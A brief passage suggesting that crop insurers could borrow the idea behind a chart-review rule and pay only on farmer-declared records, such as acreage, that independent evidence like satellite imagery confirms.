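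Crop insurers face the same problem wherever farmers supply the data themselves, such as photographs and declared acreage. They could follow the principle behind the new chart-review rule and pay only on records that match an event someone else has also recorded. For example, an insurer could accept a farmer's declared acreage only where satellite images show the same crop growing.
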